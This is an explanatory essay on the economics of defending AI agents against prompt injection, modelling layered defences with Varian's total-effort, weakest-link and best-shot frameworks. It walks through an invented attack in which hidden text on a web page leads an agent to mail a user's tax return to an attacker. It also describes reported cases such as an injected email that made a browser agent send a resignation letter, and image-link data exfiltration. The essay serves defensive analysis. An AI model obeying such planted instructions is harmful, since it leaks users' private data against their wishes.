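# Weakest link or total effort: the economics of defending AI agents against prompt injection

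## AI agents, prompt injection and defences that work most of the time

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools, such as an email account, a browser or a database. While a chatbot only answers in text, an agent can also open a web page, search a mailbox and send a message, choosing each step based on the result of the last. To do this, it has to read a lot of text that neither its user nor its operator wrote, and some of the people who write that text mean harm.

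In a prompt injection, an attacker plants text that makes an agent act against the wishes of its user or operator. The term dates from 2022. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* describes the attack as a form of social engineering, in which a third party misleads the model through material placed in the conversation. Security researchers distinguish direct injections, which the attacker types into the system, from indirect ones, which the attacker leaves in a web page, email or document that someone else's agent will later read. Agents are exposed mainly to indirect injections.

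Developers have built many defences, most of which stop some attacks and miss others. The value of such a defence depends partly on engineering and partly on how attackers and the other people responsible for security respond to it. Economists have models of these responses.

### From a web page to a stolen file

Suppose a user has an assistant that can read her mailbox, open web pages and send email. She asks it whether a certain guesthouse takes dogs. Among the reviews on the guesthouse's page, an attacker has posted a paragraph in white letters on a white background. It states that the booking system must verify every guest, and that assistants should forward the guest's latest tax return to an address given there. The attack then runs through the ordinary working loop of an agent, which Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, set out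 in their survey of 78 papers:

1. The agent's software places the developer's standing instructions and the user's question in the model's context, the single running text from which the model works.
2. The model generates a tool call, a request to open the guesthouse's page.
3. Ordinary code fetches the page and adds its text to the context, white paragraph included.
4. The model generates its next step from everything now in the context. If the paragraph sways it, that step is a search of the mailbox for a tax return.
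5. The code runs the search and adds the result to the context.
6. The model calls the email tool, with the tax return attached and the attacker's address in the recipient field.
7. The model tells the user that the guesthouse takes dogs.

Nobody has stolen a password or broken any software. Each tool did its normal job with permissions that the user had granted.

The guesthouse example is invented, but developers have built similar attacks that work. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an email that the company's own automated attacker wrote and placed in a test inbox. When the user asked the browser agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email, followed its instructions, and sent the user's chief executive a resignation letter instead of writing the reply.

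### Why the model cannot reliably tell instructions from data

Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, in which a visitor to a website types database code into a form and the database runs it. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so that the database never runs the text as a command. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that language models offer no place to apply such a fix, because a model only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the tokens so far. Nothing in that operation distinguishes instructions from the material to work on.

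Developers put separators between the parts of the context, but the model still processes the whole as one sequence, as Wang and colleagues explain. An attacker can word a passage to draw the model's attention weights (the numbers that set how strongly each piece of text influences the output) away from the developer's instructions.

Even with a better architecture, a second difficulty would remain, because users often want an agent to act on what it reads, for example by following a configuration file or doing what the accountant's email asks. Wang and colleagues call these context-dependent tasks and found that existing benchmarks largely leave them out. A defence that teaches the agent to ignore all fetched text therefore scores well on these benchmarks but fails at much of the work people buy agents to do.

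Developers train models to ignore planted text, and the training has helped. The International AI Safety Report (2025), an expert assessment led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, recorded falling success rates for prompt injection over time. But so far, the models' architecture rules out any guarantee that they will always ignore planted text.

### Two classes of defence

Microsoft (2025) distinguishes probabilistic mitigations from deterministic limits, and most later discussion relies on this distinction. A probabilistic mitigation stops any given attack only with some probability. A deterministic limit is a rule that ordinary code enforces outside the model, so that a particular attack fails whatever the model does.

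Probabilistic mitigations come in several forms:

- Training. OpenAI used reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and reward, to build an automated attacker against its browser agent, and then trained the agent on the attacks that got through.
- Classifiers. Microsoft's Prompt Shields is a separate model, trained on known injection techniques, that checks incoming text before the main model acts on it.
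- Prompt wording. In a technique called Spotlighting, software marks the untrusted text, for instance by putting a special character between all its words, and the developer's instructions warn the model not to obey anything so marked.
- Model judges. Microsoft's *Defend against indirect prompt injection attacks* lists "critic agents", which audit inputs and outputs as the main agent works. Such a judge might notice that a tax return has no bearing on a question about dogs.

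Any of these defences could protect the user's tax return, but none is certain to. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces an email that outside researchers reported to the company in 2025. The email reads like a dull follow-up to a meeting about restructuring, and it mentions in passing that the reader's assistant is fully authorised to retrieve employee records. With one particular user request, the attack worked in half of the tests. OpenAI thinks input classifiers usually miss attacks this well developed, because recognising one amounts to recognising a lie, often without the necessary context.

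An email tool that sends only to addresses on an approved list is an example of a deterministic limit. With this tool, the sixth step in the guesthouse example fails, however persuasive the white paragraph was. The guarantee covers only email, though. An agent can still leak data by displaying an image whose web address contains the stolen text, because the user's browser contacts the attacker's server to load the picture. Microsoft blocked that route in its own products after a researcher reported it, and later blocked others, such as certain untrusted links. Approved lists can also help an attacker. Poireault (2026), in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*, reports a talk by the security researcher Ariel Fogel, who described attacks that went more smoothly because the list already permitted every command they needed.

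Limits also have drawbacks. The user with the approved list cannot have her assistant write to anyone new. Wang and colleagues tested eight defences of various kinds and found that none was trustworthy, useful and fast at the same time. Those that controlled the agent's actions could triple the running cost, or refused so early that the agent became useless for complex work. Developers therefore keep the probabilistic mitigations, and applying design rules that take permissions away from an agent remains a matter of judgement.

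Asking the user to confirm an action belongs partly to each class. Code can guarantee that the question appears, but not that a tired user reads it before clicking.

### Miss rate and attack success rate

Developers usually stack several defences, and each defence that the same attack must pass is called a layer. A layer's miss rate is the share of attacks it lets through, so a classifier that stops 95 attacks in 100 has a miss rate of 5%. The miss rate depends on which attacks are used in the test, and it tends to be higher when attackers adapt to the defence. It also doesn't count false alarms, so a classifier that blocked every email would have a miss rate of zero.

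The attack success rate describes the whole system, and it can be measured per attempt or per goal, which are easy to confuse. The per-goal rate counts a goal, such as obtaining a particular file, as achieved if any attempt succeeds, so it can be much higher than the per-attempt rate for the same agents. *Security challenges in AI agent deployment*, by Zou, Lin and colleagues, reports on a public competition in which participants submitted 1.8 million attacks against 22 agents. More than 60,000 attacks succeeded, or about 3%. The talk *Current State of AI Agent Security*, which appears to describe the same contest, reports that the attackers broke every agent, a success rate of 100% per target.

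If each prompt injection attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When *p* is 5%, this chance is 40% for ten attempts and 64% for twenty. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* gives a success rate of about 50% for attackers who get ten attempts, which corresponds to a little under 7% per attempt if attempts are independent. Real attempts rarely are. A filter that caught a message once will probably catch an identical copy, while an attacker who learns from each failure succeeds more often than the formula predicts.

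### How officials and developers described the problem in 2026

Scores on direct injection had become very good by 2026. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks from OpenAI's automated attacker, and more often when the attack came through tools or outside content. The gap persisted in the next generation. Cross's *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (2026) gives OpenAI's October figures for GPT-6 Sol as 99.99% robustness to direct injection and 97.13% to indirect injection, or failure on one direct attack in 10,000 and about one indirect attack in 35. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the company's latest models had already saturated the commonly used robustness tests, so a high score on an older test is no longer very informative.

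Security agencies and OpenAI did not take such numbers to mean that the problem was solved. On 1 May CISA (2026), the American cybersecurity agency, announced joint guidance with the US National Security Agency and its counterparts in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), says that strong input controls can "partially mitigate" many common risks, and advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. That advice would exclude the assistant with the tax return in its mailbox. In June Fogel called prompt injection an unsolved architectural problem. OpenAI had written the previous December that it was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and that the company aimed to steadily raise the cost of exploiting it. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection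 Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported in August that criminals had begun to develop tools for indirect injection.

### A shared city wall

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, calls agent security a "shared responsibility" of model builders, agent deployers, tool suppliers and users in *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026). Economists have reason to be wary of shared responsibilities, as the example of a city wall shows.

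Ten households live inside a city. Each can build one stretch of wall for three coins, and each stretch saves every household one coin in expected losses to raiders. A stretch therefore saves the households ten coins in total. If all ten build, each household saves ten coins, pays three and ends up seven ahead.

The wall is a public good because it protects everyone inside, whether or not they paid, and protecting one household doesn't reduce the protection available to others. This encourages free riding, which means spending less on security because other people's spending already protects you. A household that lets the other nine build gains nine coins and pays nothing, which is better than the seven it would net by building too. Every household has the same incentive, so none builds. This is a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which nobody can do better by changing only their own choice,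 because a household that built alone would pay three coins to save one. All ten are worse off than if all had built, but no household can fix this alone.

The same temptation arises with an AI agent. The host is the company that runs the agent and connects it to tools, and a tool vendor is a company or person that supplies one of those tools. If the vendor of the page-reading tool removed invisible text from every page, the host and all its users would be safer, but the vendor would bear the cost. The comparison is imperfect because a host's classifier mainly protects the host's own customers, who may pay for it. The calculation for the wall also assumes that every stretch adds the same protection, which is doubtful if raiders can walk along the wall until they find a gap.

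### What stopping 95% of attacks could mean

A defence that stops 95% of attacks may reduce harm by 95%, by less, or not at all. Expected harm is *N* × *p* × *L*, where *N* is the number of attempts, *p* the success rate per attempt and *L* the average loss from a success. Suppose the hidden-text attack always works on an unprotected assistant, and a new classifier cuts *p* from 100% to 5%.

Harm falls by 95% if attackers carry on as before. If each attacker wants one file and makes ten independent attempts to get it, 40% of the files leak, compared with all of them before, so harm falls by 60%. Attackers might also switch from web pages to calendar invitations, which the classifier does not check. Calendar invitations are a different path, meaning a route from text the attacker controls to a harmful action. If attacks succeed as often on that path as they did on web pages before the classifier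 was added, harm does not fall, even though the classifier still stops 95% of the attacks that reach it. Harm could also fall by more than 95% if each attempt takes enough effort or money that some attackers give up. A laboratory test of the classifier measures only *p*, while *N* and *L* depend on what attackers do once the classifier is in place.

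## Total effort, weakest link and best shot

The ten households in the city-wall example had the simplest kind of defence, in which every stretch of wall added the same protection. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* describes two other kinds. A single wall may vary in height, so that raiders cross at its lowest point, or a city may have several walls, of which only the highest matters. Economists call the three cases total effort, weakest link and best shot, because security depends respectively on the sum of everyone's efforts, the smallest effort or the largest.

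Economists had long treated public goods as sums of individual contributions when Jack Hirshleifer added the other two cases, weakest link and best shot, in 1983. His best-known example, retold by Brooks in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*, is a low-lying island called Anarchia. Each islander can build a dyke along his own stretch of coast, but once the sea passes the lowest dyke it floods everyone. Many real systems fall between the pure cases. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1985), a short correction to the original paper, gives a formula for some of these mixtures that ranks the contributions from smallest to largest, multiplies each by a weight, and adds them up. The result is total effort if every weight is one, and weakest link if the smallest contribution has a weight of one and the rest have zero.

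### The model

Varian's paper, written for a workshop in 2002, applies these ideas to computer systems whose reliability depends on several people's work. Party *i* puts in effort *x*ᵢ, at a cost of *c*ᵢ per unit. The efforts combine into a single quantity *F*, which is their sum, their minimum or their maximum. The system then works with probability *P*(*F*), its reliability, and a working system is worth *v*ᵢ to party *i*. Each party's expected payoff is therefore

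*v*ᵢ *P*(*F*) − *c*ᵢ *x*ᵢ.

More effort always raises *P*, but each extra unit adds less than the one before. This basic version has no attacker, although Varian adds one at the end of the paper.

Suppose a bank and a shop depend on the same payment system. A working system is worth $10,000 to the bank and $4,000 to the shop, and a unit of effort costs either of them $1,000. Let the system's reliability be *P*(*F*) = 1 − e^(−*F*). The first unit of effort then raises reliability from zero to 63%, the second adds 23 percentage points and the third adds about 9.

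If the bank were alone, it would add effort until the benefit of a little more just equaled the cost. It would stop where 10e^(−*F*) = 1, at ln 10 or 2.30 units, which gives a reliability of 0.90. The shop alone would stop at ln 4, or 1.39 units, with a reliability of 0.75. With this choice of *P*, any party working alone stops when reliability reaches 1 − *c*/*v*, so the ratio of benefit to cost, *v*/*c*, determines how much security it wants. This stopping point can serve as the party's target.

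### Total effort: the party with more at stake pays

Suppose the bank and the shop both test the same payment software, and only the total amount of testing matters. The bank wants a total of 2.30 units and the shop wants 1.39. If the shop supplied 1.39 units, the bank would add enough to reach 2.30. The shop would then have more testing than it was willing to pay for, so it would cut back, and the bank would make up the difference. This would continue until the bank supplied all 2.30 units and the shop supplied none.

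This is the only Nash equilibrium. Varian shows that in general the party with the highest ratio of benefit to cost does all the work and everyone else free rides. If two parties tie for the highest ratio, they can split the work in any way. In the example, reliability is 0.90. The bank gets a payoff of 6.70 after paying for the testing, and the shop, which pays nothing, gets 3.60.

The social optimum maximises the sum of the two payoffs. That sum includes the shop's 4 as well as the bank's 10, so effort should continue until 14e^(−*F*) = 1, which gives 2.64 units of effort and a reliability of 0.93. The bank stops before this point because it ignores the shop's gain.

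Although the shop contributes nothing, free riding does little damage here. The combined payoff is 10.30 in equilibrium and 10.36 at the optimum, a loss of less than 1%. The party that does contribute also has most of the value at stake, so acting in its own interest is enough to bring the combined payoff close to the optimum.

Unequal costs can make the loss much larger. Suppose testing costs the bank 2 per unit but still costs the shop 1. The bank's ratio of benefit to cost is now 5, still above the shop's 4, so the bank does all the testing. It stops at 1.61 units, which gives a reliability of 0.80. At the optimum, the shop would do all the testing because its costs are lower, and it would supply 2.64 units. The equilibrium now loses almost a quarter of the achievable combined payoff, partly because the bank does the testing at twice the shop's unit cost.

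### Weakest link: each party matches the other

Now suppose that every payment passes through two machines, one maintained by the bank and one by the shop, and that reliability depends on the worse-maintained machine. Effort beyond the other party's is wasted, so each party matches the other's effort up to its own target. If the shop puts in 1 unit, the bank does too, but if the shop puts in 3, the bank stops at its target of 2.30.

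As a result, every pair of equal efforts from 0 to 1.39 is a Nash equilibrium. Zero is included because the bank gains nothing by maintaining its machine if the shop neglects its own. Above 1.39, the shop no longer matches the bank's effort.

In the best of these equilibria, both parties put in 1.39 units and reliability is 0.75. The party with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost now determines how secure everyone is. The bank would like to spend more, but its extra spending would not raise reliability.

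Raising the minimum by one unit takes a unit of effort from both parties, so the social optimum is where 14e^(−*x*) = 2. Each party then puts in 1.95 units, and reliability is 0.86. Even this optimum is less reliable than the 0.93 of total effort, because each gain in reliability takes twice as much effort.

Hirshleifer's corrected diagram has the same shape. The two parties' responses coincide along the line of equal contributions until the less willing party reaches its limit, and the efficient point lies further up that line, between the two parties' limits. In the example, the limits are 1.39 and 2.30, and the efficient level is 1.95. Between the limits, one party can gain only at the other's expense. Moving from 1.39 to 1.95 raises the bank's payoff by 0.51 and lowers the shop's by 0.13. The bank could pay the shop 0.30 to do the extra maintenance, leaving both better off. Without such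 a payment, or a legal rule in its place, the shop has no reason to do more. Varian works out different liability rules for total effort and weakest link.

### Best shot: the party with less at stake may pay

Suppose instead that the bank and the shop can each build a fraud filter, and every payment passes through both. If the weaker filter catches nothing the stronger one misses, only the stronger one affects how much fraud is caught. In the workshop text, Varian treats this case as equivalent to total effort and says that only the party with the highest ratio of benefit to cost will contribute.

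That outcome is an equilibrium. If the bank builds a filter of 2.30 units, the shop has no reason to build anything. But suppose the shop has built a filter of 1.39 units and the bank has built none. Under total effort, the bank would add 0.92 units, which would raise reliability from 0.75 to 0.90 and gain the bank 1.50 at a cost of 0.92. Under best shot, a filter of 0.92 units would add nothing because it would be weaker than the shop's. The bank would have to build a complete filter of its own, at a cost of 2.30, for the same gain of 1.50.

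So the bank relies on the shop's filter, which gives it a payoff of 7.50, rather than building a better one for a payoff of 6.70. The shop keeps its filter because its payoff is 1.61 with it and zero without it. This is therefore a second Nash equilibrium, in which the party with less at stake provides the only filter and reliability is 0.75 instead of 0.90. Varian's equivalence fails because a larger effort replaces a smaller one under best shot instead of adding to it, as it does under total effort.

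The second equilibrium disappears if the stakes differ enough. With the shop's value fixed at 4, the bank would start building its own filter once a working system was worth about 14.8 to it.

Chowdhury, Lee and Sheremeta (2013), in *Top guns may not fire*, proved a related result for contests between groups. In their model, several groups compete for a prize that every member of the winning group enjoys, and only the highest effort in each group counts. In equilibrium, at most one member of each group makes any effort. There is always an equilibrium in which that member is the one who values the prize most. But if two members' valuations are not too far apart, there may also be "perverse equilibria" in which the most motivated member free rides on the one with less to gain. Unlike in Varian's model, rival groups also choose their efforts, but the bank and the shop show that this kind of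 free riding can happen without a contest.

The equilibria of the example compare as follows, with payoffs in thousands of dollars.

| Case | Bank's effort | Shop's effort | Reliability | Combined payoff | Reliability at the optimum | Combined payoff at the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total effort | 2.30 | 0 | 0.90 | 10.30 | 0.93 | 10.36 |
| Weakest link, best equilibrium | 1.39 | 1.39 | 0.75 | 7.73 | 0.86 | 8.11 |
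| Weakest link, worst equilibrium | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.86 | 8.11 |
| Best shot, bank pays | 2.30 | 0 | 0.90 | 10.30 | 0.93 | 10.36 |
| Best shot, shop pays | 0 | 1.39 | 0.75 | 9.11 | 0.93 | 10.36 |

In *Secure or Insure?*, Grossklags, Christin and Chuang (2008) extended Varian's model to any number of players and let each player also buy self-insurance, such as a backup, which reduces the player's own loss without protecting anyone else. They reached a more pessimistic conclusion about best shot, finding no equilibrium in which anyone pays for protection. They argue that as soon as one player secures the system, all the others stop, and if nobody secures it, everyone wants to, so the players switch back and forth forever.

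This argument leaves out the player who pays for protection. If protection costs less than both the expected loss and the insurance, that player has no reason to stop while the others do nothing, so an arrangement with one payer and many free riders is stable. The players still have to settle who pays, however, and when they are identical, the model gives no basis for choosing one.

The lack of an obvious volunteer can make a larger group less safe. *Redundancy and Reliability* (Cheng, 2005) shows that when organisations assign two or more people to a key task that any one of them could do alone, extra redundancy can reduce reliability because people free ride. A small calculation makes this plausible. Suppose any one of *n* identical people can secure a system completely at a cost of 1, and each of them loses 10 if nobody does. They can't communicate, so each acts with some probability.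 In a symmetric equilibrium, each must be indifferent between paying 1 for certain and risking a loss of 10, so the chance that all the others do nothing is one in ten. The chance that nobody acts is then 0.1 to the power *n*/(*n* − 1), which is 1% with two people and nearly 8% with ten.

### What happens as parties are added

For larger groups, Varian first considers parties who value the system equally but have different costs. The party with the lowest cost alone determines reliability under total effort, while the party with the highest cost does so under weakest link, even in the best equilibrium. Suppose a working system is worth 10 to each of two parties, whose costs are 1 and 2 per unit of effort. Reliability is 0.90 under total effort and at most 0.80 under weakest link. If two more parties join, with costs of 0.5 and 5, reliability under total effort rises to 0.95, but the maximum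 under weakest link falls to 0.50.

Adding a party can lower the lowest cost in the group or raise the highest, but it can't raise the lowest or lower the highest. Total-effort systems therefore tend to become more reliable as they grow, while weakest-link systems tend to become less reliable. If each party's cost is equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and the value of the system, the expected reliability with *n* parties is *n*/(*n* + 1) under total effort and at most 1/(*n* + 1) under weakest link. With nine parties, expected reliability is 90% under total effort and at most 10% under weakest link.

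If all parties have the same costs and values, the best equilibrium under weakest link is socially optimal, whatever the size of the group. The socially optimal effort depends on the average cost and the best equilibrium depends on the highest cost, and these are equal when the parties are identical. Each party bears the cost of its own unit of effort and receives its own share of the benefit, so the calculation for the whole group is each party's calculation multiplied by *n*. The failure in the bank-and-shop example came entirely from the difference between the two parties.

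Under total effort, the combined effort of identical parties falls further below the optimum as their number grows. If each values the system at 10 and pays 1 per unit of effort, no one adds more once the total reaches 2.30 units, so reliability stays at 0.90 however many join. For ten parties, the optimal total is 4.61 units, which gives a reliability of 0.99, so the system fails ten times as often as it would at the optimum.

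These results for total effort assume that the task stays the same size when the group grows. Grossklags and colleagues define total effort as the average contribution instead of the sum, which suits an attacker who works through a network one machine at a time. A party's own effort then covers only its share of the network. Suppose each party expects to lose 10 without protection, and full protection costs each of them 2. Whatever the size of the group, everyone is better off if they all buy full protection. But in a group of *n*, each party's own protection saves it only 10/*n*, which is less than 2 when there are more than five parties, so nobody buys any. The households in the city-wall example faced the same problem.

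### Whether groups reach the best weakest-link equilibrium

The 0.75 for weakest link depends on the bank and the shop both settling on 1.39 units, the highest of infinitely many equilibria. Varian considers this natural, because both parties prefer it to all the others. Hirshleifer also placed the equilibrium at the upper limit. In a later textbook, quoted by Brooks, Jack and David Hirshleifer argue for this outcome with a two-player game. Contributing costs a player 1, and each receives 2 if both contribute, for a net gain of 1. If neither contributes, both get nothing, and a lone contributor loses 1. They consider it "sensible" for each player to contribute.

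In this weakest-link game, a player gains on average from contributing only if the probability that everyone else contributes is greater than the cost divided by the benefit, which is one half here. With one other player, that player must be more than 50% likely to contribute. With nine others who decide independently, each must be more than about 93% likely to contribute. If the cost rises from 1 to 1.5, these thresholds rise to 75% and about 97%. Everyone contributing is still an equilibrium in all of these cases, but it requires more confidence in the other players as their number or the cost increases.

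*Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990) introduced the laboratory version, which economists call the minimum-effort game. Each player chooses an effort level, pays for it, and earns an amount that rises with the lowest level chosen in the group. Everyone does best if everyone chooses the highest level, yet over repeated rounds large groups often fell to the lowest.

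The payoffs help explain why. Suppose players choose a level from one to seven, pay one coin per level, and receive two coins for each level of the group's minimum. If all choose seven, each earns seven coins. If a single player chooses one, that player earns one coin and each of the others loses five. A player who has lost five coins has good reason to choose a lower level next time. Once everyone is choosing one, no player can raise the minimum alone, so the group has trouble recovering.

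Later experiments support this reading. According to Myung and Romero (2013), studies have typically found that coordination becomes harder as groups grow and as effort costs more, the same two changes that raised the thresholds in the textbook game. Di Girolamo and Drouvelis (2015) also cite several experiments in which larger groups settled on lower effort. Varian's result that identical parties reach the optimum at any group size therefore needs a large qualification, because a large group may well not reach the optimum even though it remains available.

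Grossklags and colleagues made a similar argument mathematically. If each player has some small chance of making no effort, the chance that at least one does so approaches certainty as the group grows. If each player's chance is 1%, the group's is about 10% with ten players and 95% with three hundred. Players can also insure themselves instead of contributing to the shared defence, which makes that defence more fragile. Suppose the expected loss is 10, full protection costs 2 and full insurance costs 4. Matching the others is better than insuring only if the lowest effort in the group is above 75% of full protection. A player who expects anything less buys insurance and makes no protective effort, which reduces the minimum to zero for everyone else.

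Brooks points out that an islander of Anarchia who distrusts his neighbours can instead build a dyke around all of his own land, including the inland side. If two people split a square island down the middle, each has a coast two sides long, and the inland boundary adds a third. Enclosing his own land therefore costs an islander 50% more than building a dyke along his coast alone.

If the two islanders have the same values at stake as the bank and the shop, the one with 10 at stake gets 6.11 in the best weakest-link equilibrium and 5.65 behind a complete dyke of her own. She should therefore cooperate if she expects her neighbour to do his part, and enclose her land if she expects his dyke to be lower than about 1.14 units. This option limits how much people who can afford to enclose their own land lose when a weakest-link system fails. It also means the island isn't strictly a weakest-link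 case, which is Brooks's main complaint about the example.

Cornes (2007) studied "weaker-link" goods, a softened version of weakest link in which low contributions count for more but don't alone decide the outcome. These goods have a single equilibrium. If a little extra effort by the bank still helped when the shop lagged behind, the bank would no longer match the shop's effort exactly, and the long range of equilibria would disappear.

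It is less certain how far the laboratory results apply to companies. Feri, Irlenbusch and Sutter (2010), in *Efficiency Gains from Team-Based Coordination*, note that most of this research had studied individuals, whereas in practice teams often have to coordinate with other teams. They found that teams coordinated more efficiently than individuals. Since the parties that share a computer system are usually organisations, experiments on individuals may exaggerate the coordination problem.

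### Who should move first

In most of the experiments described so far, players choose without seeing what the others have done. In theory, letting them choose in turn solves the weakest-link problem. If the shop goes first and puts in 1.39 units, the bank matches it. If the bank goes first, it also chooses 1.39, because it knows the shop will match it up to that point and no further. Varian shows that the best of the simultaneous equilibria is the only equilibrium of the sequential game, whoever goes first.

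Experimental evidence supports this. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, had people contribute in sequence under all three rules. The theory predicted the least free riding under weakest link and the most under best shot, and the results strongly confirmed this. These good results are compatible with the poor ones in minimum-effort experiments, because a player who has seen the other's contribution does not need to trust anyone.

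Under total effort, taking turns can lower reliability. If the shop goes first, it contributes nothing because it knows the bank will supply 2.30 units anyway, and reliability stays at 0.90. If the bank goes first, it can supply 2.30 units for a payoff of 6.70, or do nothing and leave the shop to supply 1.39 units, for a payoff of 7.50. The bank does nothing, so reliability falls to 0.75 and the shop's payoff drops from 3.60 to 1.61. Varian concludes that the party with the lower ratio of benefit to cost should move first, and that taking turns never makes a total-effort system more reliable than simultaneous choice. In this example, best shot gives the same outcome as total effort for each order.

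The bank can shift the cost of testing onto the shop only if its refusal to pay is binding. Once the shop has supplied 1.39 units of testing, the bank would gain 0.58 by adding another 0.92 units. If the shop expects the bank to do that, the shop supplies nothing and waits for the bank to pay for everything. The bank could make its refusal binding by, for example, setting a security budget that it cannot reopen until the following year.

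## Which model fits an AI agent's defences

Varian remarks that many systems mix total effort, weakest link and best shot. AI agents are one example. Defensive layers on the same attack path behave like total effort if they fail independently, and like best shot if they fail on the same attacks. If an attacker can choose among several paths, the agent as a whole becomes a weakest-link system. This all depends on the layers' miss rates, regardless of who pays for the layers.

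### From miss rates to effort

An attack has to pass every layer on its path, so what counts is the share of attacks that all the layers miss. To compare this share with Varian's reliability, write a layer's miss rate as

*m* = e^(−*x*)

and call *x* the layer's effort. A layer that stops nothing has an effort of zero. A layer that misses 10% of attacks has an effort of 2.30, and every further tenfold cut in the miss rate adds another 2.30. Effort here measures what a layer achieves, whatever it cost. The payment system in the bank-and-shop example followed the same formula, because it failed with probability e^(−*F*).

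Suppose a path has three layers with efforts *x*₁, *x*₂ and *x*₃. If they fail independently, an attack that has passed one layer is no more likely than any other to pass the next. The joint miss rate is then the product of the three:

e^(−*x*₁) × e^(−*x*₂) × e^(−*x*₃) = e^(−(*x*₁ + *x*₂ + *x*₃)).

The efforts add up, as they do under total effort. Three layers that each miss 10% let through one attack in a thousand.

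Now suppose that any attack that passes the strongest layer also passes the weaker ones. This is the best-shot model, in which the joint miss rate equals the strongest layer's, e^(−max(*x*₁, *x*₂, *x*₃)), and the weaker layers add no protection. Three layers that each miss 10% of attacks together let through 10%, a hundred times as many as if they failed independently.

For given miss rates, layers protect least under best shot. They can do better than total effort, because two layers that each miss 10% of attacks might miss entirely different ones and together stop everything. Only measurement can show how much the misses of real layers overlap, but the layers' design gives some indication. *Caging the Agents* (2026) describes a healthcare agent with a sandbox, a proxy that keeps passwords and keys away from the agent, rules on where data may go, and labels in the prompt that mark untrusted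 text. The prompt labels are the most brittle layer because they work only if the model follows them. The other three are deterministic limits, so they still apply when injected text manipulates the model. Two classifiers trained on the same examples would be much more likely to fail together.

Paths combine differently from layers, because an attacker needs to get through only one path. Let *X*ⱼ be the joint effort of the layers on path *j*. An attacker who has one try and knows how strong each path is takes the path with the highest miss rate. The attack success rate per attempt is therefore e^(−min(*X*ⱼ)), which depends only on the least defended path, so the weakest-link model applies.

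Security engineers use the same structure in attack trees, diagrams that break an attack into steps. An AND gate means that the attacker has to complete every step below it, and an OR gate means that any one will do (*Efficient Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis*, 2021). Layers correspond to AND gates and paths to OR gates. *Quantitative Questions on Attack-Defense Trees* (2012) calculates an attacker's minimum cost by adding the costs of steps that are all necessary and taking the lowest cost among alternatives. In its example, one route needs two steps costing €100 and €200, and another needs a single step costing €400, so the cheapest attack costs €300. Effort follows the same arithmetic because logarithms turn a product of miss rates into a sum.

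The derivation assumes that the miss rates describe the attacks the attacker will use, which becomes doubtful once the attacker adapts. It also assumes that success is worth the same on every path, but a weak path that leads only to a list of public holidays hardly matters. Finally, it assumes that adding a layer leaves the others working as before. *DefenseComposer* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that layers can interfere with one another, for example when one rewrites text that the next needs to check. When attacks were tailored to each stack of defences, a stack of four layers and a different stack of two both let through 8%, so the number of layers is a poor estimate of effort.

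### A strong path beside a weak one

Suppose an attacker can reach the guesthouse assistant through a web page or through a booking tool's replies. The web path has three independent layers that each miss 10% of attacks, so 0.1% get through. The tool path has one layer, which misses 20%. The effort is 6.91 on the web path and 1.61 on the tool path.

An attacker who knows this uses the booking tool and succeeds 20% of the time. If the host adds a fourth web layer that also misses 10% of attacks, the web path lets through one attack in 10,000. A test of the web path alone would show a tenfold improvement, but the attacker would still succeed 20% of the time through the booking tool.

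The host could cut the attacker's success rate from 20% to 2% without buying anything, by moving one of the three web layers to the tool path. This would raise the web path's miss rate to 1% and lower the tool path's to 2%. The calculation assumes that the layer works equally well in its new place and fails independently of the layer already there. A classifier trained on web pages may do worse on the terse output of a booking tool.

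The fourth web layer helps against attackers who don't choose how they reach the agent. Suppose they post the same hidden paragraph wherever they can, so that 99% of attacks come through web pages and 1% through the tool. The fourth layer then cuts the average success rate per attempt from 0.30% to 0.21%. This reduces harm from indiscriminate attackers by almost a third, but the layer does nothing against an attacker who has studied the agent.

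### One try or many

An attacker who tries each path once succeeds if any of the attempts does. If path *j* has a joint miss rate of *M*ⱼ and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *M*₁)(1 − *M*₂)…(1 − *M*ₙ).

With the original web and tool paths, this comes to 20.08%, barely more than the 20% from using the tool path alone. The fourth web layer lowers it to 20.01%.

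The difference between the two attackers is much larger when the paths are equally strong. Suppose an agent has ten paths that each miss 2% of attacks. An attacker with one try succeeds 2% of the time, while an attacker who tries all ten succeeds 18% of the time. Strengthening any one path now helps a little, so the agent is closer to Cornes's weaker-link case. When miss rates are small, letting an attacker try all ten paths has about the same effect as removing a layer that misses 10% of attacks from every path, a loss of about 2.30 units of effort on each.

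Attackers can also repeat their attempts on one path. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) gives a formula for how strong each of *n* layers has to be to keep the chance of any breach at *L* over *N* attacks:

*p* = (1 − (1 − *L*)^(1/*N*))^(1/*n*),

where *p* is each layer's miss rate. With three layers and an acceptable chance of breach of one in a thousand, each layer may miss 10% if there is a single attack. For a thousand attacks each may miss only 1%, and for a million only 0.1%. When *L* is small, the path's total effort has to be about ln *N* + ln(1/*L*), so a thousandfold increase in attacks requires another 6.91 units of effort, however many layers share the burden. The formula treats both layers and attacks as independent.

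### Defences that every path shares

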